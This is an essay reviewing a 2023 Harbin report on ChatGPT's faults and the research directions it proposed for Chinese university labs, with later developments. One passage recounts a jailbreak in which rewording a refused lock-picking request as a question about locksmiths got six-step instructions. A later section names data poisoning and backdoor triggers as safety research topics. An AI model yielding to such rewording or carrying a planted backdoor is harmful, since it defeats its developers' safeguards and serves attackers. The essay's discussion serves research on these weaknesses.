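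The weights also don't include the training data or the feedback. McCoy told Quanta Magazine that anyone studying an AI system's abilities should choose one whose training data is available, but for most models it isn't. Ai2's OLMo, released in 2024, is an exception, though Ai2 is a non-profit with more resources than most university laboratories. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that closed laboratories will train their models continuously on users' reactions, and so pull clearly ahead of open ones in that area. That advantage would come from feedback, Che and Ming Liu's third resource, and cheaper chips wouldn't do much to reduce it.

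### The American chip rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States closed one of the ways around its export controls. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips remotely, in data centres in other countries. BIS (2026), the American export control agency, described the new rule as a way to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China.

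Lawyers would have to determine whether a Chinese public university counts as a company under this rule. The direct effect is probably small either way, because a group that rents a few dozen GPUs abroad is unlikely to reach a "significant" amount. The indirect effect could be larger, because Chinese universities benefit from open-weight models that Chinese companies train. If those companies lose access to computing power abroad, they may release new models less often.

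Wang and colleagues propose a national platform with a shared pool of computing power and a test environment for training large models, partly to lower university teams' costs. They also want leading companies to open their software tools to universities, with tax relief for joint projects. They don't estimate how much computing power Chinese universities have or would need. A shared pool would ease the shortage that He Lianghua complained about in Shanghai, but it wouldn't bring universities any users.

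## The research directions proposed for academic researchers

Che and Ming Liu responded to the gap between universities and companies by pointing out that ChatGPT still had many faults, and suggested that NLP researchers work on those in the short term. Their list has twelve items, grouped into improving the model, understanding it and applying it. For the longer term, they wanted models to learn from more than text.

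### Improving the model

The list starts with making models more reliable and up to date. ChatGPT made things up, and its training data ended in 2021. Microsoft's New Bing already added search results and links to a chatbot's answers, but Che and Ming Liu noted that it still made factual errors. They also saw a conflict between reliability and creativity, because a model limited to established facts can't write much fiction. One suggestion was to let users choose which they want.

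Search would not have fixed every error, though, because ChatGPT could state a fact correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In a test from the report's opening chapter, a user asked whether Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren were the same person. Lu Xun was the pen name of Zhou Shuren, one of China's most famous writers. ChatGPT answered that they were two different people, but in the same reply gave Lu Xun's real name as Zhou Shuren.

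That kind of failure belongs under the second item, symbolic reasoning, which covers arithmetic and logic. The third is to depend less on labelled data. Instruction tuning and RLHF both need a lot of careful human work, which makes it harder to adapt a model to a particular industry. The fourth is to handle more languages, and the less common ones better. InstructGPT's few non-English instructions were spread over 20 languages, including Chinese.

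### Sixty-five graduates and seven departments

Che and Ming Liu wrote that ChatGPT could not do even slightly complicated arithmetic or logic, and blamed a "natural limitation" of generative language models. They referred readers to the tests in earlier chapters for examples of its faults. One test is a civil service problem in which seven departments share 65 graduates, and the task is to find the smallest number the administrative department can get if it gets more than any other.

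If the administrative department gets x graduates, each of the other six can take at most x − 1. Everyone needs a place, so:

x + 6(x − 1) ≥ 65, which gives 7x ≥ 71, or x ≥ 10.14

The answer is therefore 11. With 10, the other departments could take 9 each, which makes 64 and leaves one graduate without a job.

ChatGPT also set up an inequality. It gave the administrative department x graduates and the other six a total of 65 − x, required x > 65 − x, and got 33. The algebra is correct, but ChatGPT misread "more than any other" as "more than all the others combined". A calculator would not have helped, so the test is poor evidence that generative models have trouble with symbols.

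The other two chatbots reasoned worse than their answers suggest. YouChat answered 9 and allocated the graduates as 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6 and 6, which adds up to 49 and leaves out 16 of the 65. Perplexity AI's answer was right and available online, but its reasoning was doubtful. It divided 65 by 7, got 9 each with 2 left over, and added the 2 to the administrative department. With 66 graduates, the same method gives 12, although 11 would still be enough.

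Che and Ming Liu thought external tools might help. Meta's Toolformer is a language model that writes requests to a calculator or another program and uses the results. Other researchers had models write short Python or SQL programs, then ran them. Che and Liu saw this as a useful way to combine neural networks with symbolic knowledge.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's generative language model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge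 guided the approach, but in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Any natural limitation of generative models is therefore far above the level of a civil service examination.

The advice about tools has held up better than the diagnosis. Lean is the sort of outside symbolic system that Che and Ming Liu had in mind, but they wanted programs to do the calculations that a language model got wrong. Here the model helped to find the argument, and Lean verified it.

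### Understanding the model

The second group of items begins with architecture. GPT models use only a decoder, which reads text from left to right. Google's T5 and Meta's BART add an encoder, which first reads the whole input in both directions. Che and Ming Liu saw two advantages in the GPT design. A decoder can learn from all the text in a batch, while an encoder-decoder model learns from only half of it. It can also have twice as many layers in the same amount of memory. But it reads the user's request in only one direction, so it may understand less of it. They wanted a design that was both efficient and good at comprehension.

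They also wanted better ways to call up the knowledge inside a model. Each existing method required tedious human work. People had to write instructions for instruction tuning, compare answers for RLHF, and write out the intermediate steps in the worked examples that users show the model in chain-of-thought prompting.

Evaluation was another problem, because human graders are slow and apply different standards, and no automatic measure of a chatbot's answers was fully objective. Even with several good measures, researchers would need a way to combine them into one overall judgment. The last problem in this group was that nobody could explain why ChatGPT could reason in steps or do simple arithmetic. Che and Ming Liu expected an explanation to help researchers improve ChatGPT.

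### Applying it

ChatGPT did badly in fields such as finance and medicine, for which it had too little suitable data. Che and Ming Liu proposed adapting it to each field using the field's unlabelled text, a small number of labelled examples and any existing databases of expert knowledge. They also wanted personal models that learn from a user's past conversations, since ChatGPT treated everyone alike.

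The third direction is efficient computing, because training and running large models was too expensive for ordinary companies and individuals. The fourth, dealing with the risks, conflicts somewhat with personalisation, because the conversations needed to personalise a model are also the ones users would least like leaked.

### Raters, locksmiths and the law

In the opening chapter, Che and colleagues used "alignment" to mean matching a model's answers to what people expect, which for OpenAI meant truthful, harmless and helpful answers. They credited RLHF with much of ChatGPT's success at this, but warned that it passes the raters' preferences on to the model. An unrepresentative group of raters can introduce new biases. Raters also tended to prefer longer answers, which look more thorough, and this made ChatGPT long-winded.

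Yongdong Xu, Cuiyun Gao and Qingfu Zhu, who wrote the chapter on datasets, added that a rater's mood can affect the ranking and that raters' opinions may differ from those of most later users. OpenAI had hired 40 annotators for InstructGPT, so their tastes could affect many conversations.

The training was also easy to get around by rewording the question. ChatGPT refused to explain how to pick a lock because lock-picking was illegal and immoral, but when asked how professional locksmiths pick locks, it gave instructions in six steps.

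Besides monopoly, Che and colleagues listed six risks: misuse, false information, leaks of private data, psychological harm to users, harmful speech and intellectual property disputes. Their examples of misuse were cheating in exams, improper use in academic writing and fake news. Under false information, they worried about bad medical and legal advice, and that people misled by chatbots might come to distrust information in general. All of these risks come from a model's mistakes or from what people do with it, not from a system pursuing its own aims.

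They were not impressed by technical defences against misuse. OpenAI's own detector recognised only 26% of AI-written text. DetectGPT, from Stanford, uses another model to reword a passage and measures how much the probability of the text changes. A large change suggests that an AI wrote the original. The method needs no training examples, but it does need access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial models didn't provide.

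In the last chapter, Che and Ming Liu concluded that technical methods could deal with some of the risks, but that more of them would need legal and other measures, with help from experts in other fields. This makes sense for intellectual property, where people have to decide who owns a text before any program can enforce it. It is less convincing for biased raters or the locksmith trick, which are faults in how developers train a model. This item also gives an NLP researcher little to do because, unlike most of the others, it doesn't name a technical problem.

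### From text to the world

The long-term plan rests on the observation that people don't learn language from text alone. They connect words with what they hear, see and touch. Che and Ting Liu had made a similar forecast in 2022, and in the 2023 report Che and Ming Liu linked it to the "World Scope" of Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, who had set out the idea in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020). It divides the sources of information for NLP into five levels:

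- WS1: small collections of text
- WS2: text from the web
- WS3: sight and hearing
- WS4: action in the physical world
- WS5: interaction with human society

Che and Ming Liu put the pretrained models behind ChatGPT at WS2. They thought ChatGPT had then jumped straight to WS5 by talking with people, leaving WS3 and WS4 to be filled in. They expected that once a version of ChatGPT could handle images and sound (WS3) and act through a body (WS4), artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities, would follow in the near future.

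The jump to WS5 is doubtful. The levels describe where a model gets its information, and ChatGPT got nearly all of its information from text. People's reactions in conversation change its parameters only if the developers use them in later training. And if ChatGPT did skip two levels, models don't have to go through the levels in order, which makes them less useful as a plan.

The case for WS4 is stronger. A model can learn from text that pianos are heavy, but text describes only a small part of what happens when someone carries one upstairs. It is harder to say whether a system needs that experience to understand the word "heavy" or only to move furniture, and Che and Ming Liu didn't argue for their answer.

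### Another agenda, from Shenzhen

About six months later, Xuebo Liu, Baotian Hu, Kehai Chen and Min Zhang of Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus published their own agenda, *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向* ("Key Technologies and Future Directions of Large Models"), in the journal of China's national science foundation. They reviewed current work on base models, alignment with human preferences, running and evaluating models, models that combine text with other media, and safety. From this they drew three directions for China, explicitly leaving computing power aside.

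The first direction is basic theory, which includes explaining how models work, as in Che and Ming Liu's list, and continual learning, in which a model keeps taking in new facts after its training. Continual learning is a more specific answer to out-of-date knowledge than adding search results. The Shenzhen group wanted the next generation of models to have Chinese at its core, whereas Che and Ming Liu asked for more languages. Liu and his colleagues wrote about base models that China could control itself, a natural emphasis in a funding agency's journal.

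Their second direction roughly matches WS3 and WS4. They wanted models to learn from images and sound, and from the feedback robots get when they act in the real world. They also asked for smaller versions of these models that run on limited hardware.

The Shenzhen group's third direction is safety, which Che and Ming Liu had included as part of one of their twelve items. The group proposed checking training data for "poisoned" examples, which an attacker plants to corrupt a model, and looking for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave as the attacker wants. It also called for safety measures and a platform for testing models. Its proposal to screen model output for ideologically unsuitable content is about political control, but the work on poisoning and backdoors gives researchers the kind of definite technical problem that the Harbin report lacked.

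### What a small laboratory can do

Neither group sorted its proposals by cost, although cost decides what most university researchers can attempt. Suppose a laboratory has a few servers and can download open-weight models, but can't pretrain a large model. Its prospects on Che and Ming Liu's twelve items would be roughly these:

| Item | What the laboratory needs | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Good questions, graders, access to models | Good |
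| Internal mechanisms | Open weights, a few GPUs | Good |
| Efficient computing | Open weights, a few GPUs | Good |
| Special domains | A partner such as a hospital, some expert labels | Good |
| Less labelled data | Open weights, fine-tuning | Good |
| Calling up knowledge | Open weights, problems with checkable answers | Good |
| Reliability and currency | A model and a search engine | Fair |
| Symbolic reasoning | Checkable problems, enough GPUs for reinforcement learning | Fair |
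| More languages | Native speakers, new text, fine-tuning | Fair |
| Risks | Open weights for testing attacks and defences | Fair |
| Personalisation | Many users' conversations over a long period | Poor |
| Architecture | Many pretraining runs | Poor |

Some of this work, such as compression, needs little computing power. According to the Shenzhen review from Harbin Institute of Technology, a method called OPTQ can compress a GPT model with 175 billion parameters in about four GPU-hours, storing each parameter in three or four bits. At four bits, the parameters take up 87.5 gigabytes instead of 350, so two 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold them. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 355 GPU-years, or about 3.1 million GPU-hours. Even allowing for different processors, a university can try many compression methods using a tiny fraction of the compute needed for one training run.

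A laboratory doesn't always need a large model's weights. In the 2023 report's chapter on training and deployment, Ming Liu, Conghui Zhu and Buzhou Tang described how researchers had asked GPT-3 to write out its reasoning on many problems and then used the results to train much smaller models. This also replaces some human labelling, but the small model learns from whatever the company's model produces, including its errors.

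Architecture research is at the other extreme, because a group has to pretrain two designs to compare them fairly, and results from small models may not hold for large ones. The Shenzhen researchers reported that developers of large models already generally preferred decoder-only designs, so a university with a better idea would also have to persuade a company to spend a lot of money on it.

Personalisation is hard to study because universities have few users, a point Che and Ming Liu made in their complaint about companies. A group could recruit volunteers for a few months, which would be enough to test a method but not to find out how millions of people use a personal model.

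### What Che's group did next

Che's later work follows the agenda most closely on reasoning. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on the long chains of thought in reasoning models. Qiguang Chen, also at Harbin, is its first author and Che its last. The survey regards these chains as central to the success of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and programming. They are a different remedy from the calculators and program interpreters proposed in 2023.

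They define a short chain of thought by three restrictions. It has at most a small number of steps, B_s; each step leads only to the next one; and no step occurs twice. A long chain relaxes all three:

- The limit rises to B_l, which is much larger than B_s.
- One step can branch into several alternatives.
- The model can return to an earlier step and correct it.

The graduates problem shows why the last change matters. After reaching 33, a model could test whether 32 would also work. The remaining 33 graduates can go to six departments with no more than six in each, so 32 is enough, and the model has a reason to recheck its inequality. A short chain leaves no room for this test.

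Chen and colleagues also review research on calling up knowledge, the problem that Che and Ming Liu had raised in 2023. Some researchers got long chains of reasoning out of pretrained models by changing only the prompt or how the model chooses its next token. Others used reinforcement learning with simple scoring rules, so nobody had to write out worked solutions. This worked easily with Alibaba's Qwen models, which already tended to check their work and backtrack, but Meta's Llama models needed examples first. A small laboratory can therefore do useful work on reasoning, though its results depend partly on someone else's pretraining.

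The survey covers conflicting findings on how much reasoning a model should do. Several studies found that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning chain up to a point and then falls, which researchers call overthinking. Two others found no significant relationship between length and accuracy. One explanation is a "reasoning boundary", a level of difficulty beyond which a given model's performance drops. A research group can study many of these questions about mechanisms by running existing models.

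Che's other main subject of 2025 wasn't among the twelve items. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI4Research*, surveyed the use of AI in scientific research, with Che as one of the corresponding authors. They divide it into five tasks: understanding papers, surveying a literature, making discoveries, writing and peer review. In their notation, a complete system is a chain of functions, each of which works on the output of the one before:

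A = A_PR ∘ A_AW ∘ A_SD ∘ A_AS ∘ A_SC

The stages run from right to left, from scientific comprehension (SC) to peer review (PR). Reliability matters more in a sequence because an early misreading affects every later stage. If each of the five stages were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right only 59% of the time.

Che and colleagues hinted at this subject in the opening chapter of the 2023 report, where they encouraged researchers to look for urgent problems in other sciences that their own methods could solve. They mentioned AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and DeepMind's work on controlling the plasma in fusion reactors. *AI4Research* includes a similar example, the Virtual Lab, in which people and AI systems together designed small antibody fragments that bind to new variants of the virus that causes Covid-19.

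Both 2025 surveys and the survey of NLP tasks by Qin and colleagues come with public collections of papers and other resources. A university group can produce work like this without a large computing cluster, although keeping up with the literature takes a lot of people. *AI4Research* has sixteen authors, including one at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

Che's views on academic writing also seem to have softened. In 2023 he and his colleagues listed researchers' use of ChatGPT for writing as a form of misconduct. Two years later, Chen and colleagues treated AI for academic writing as its own research field, with one branch for tools that help an author and another for systems that write the whole paper.
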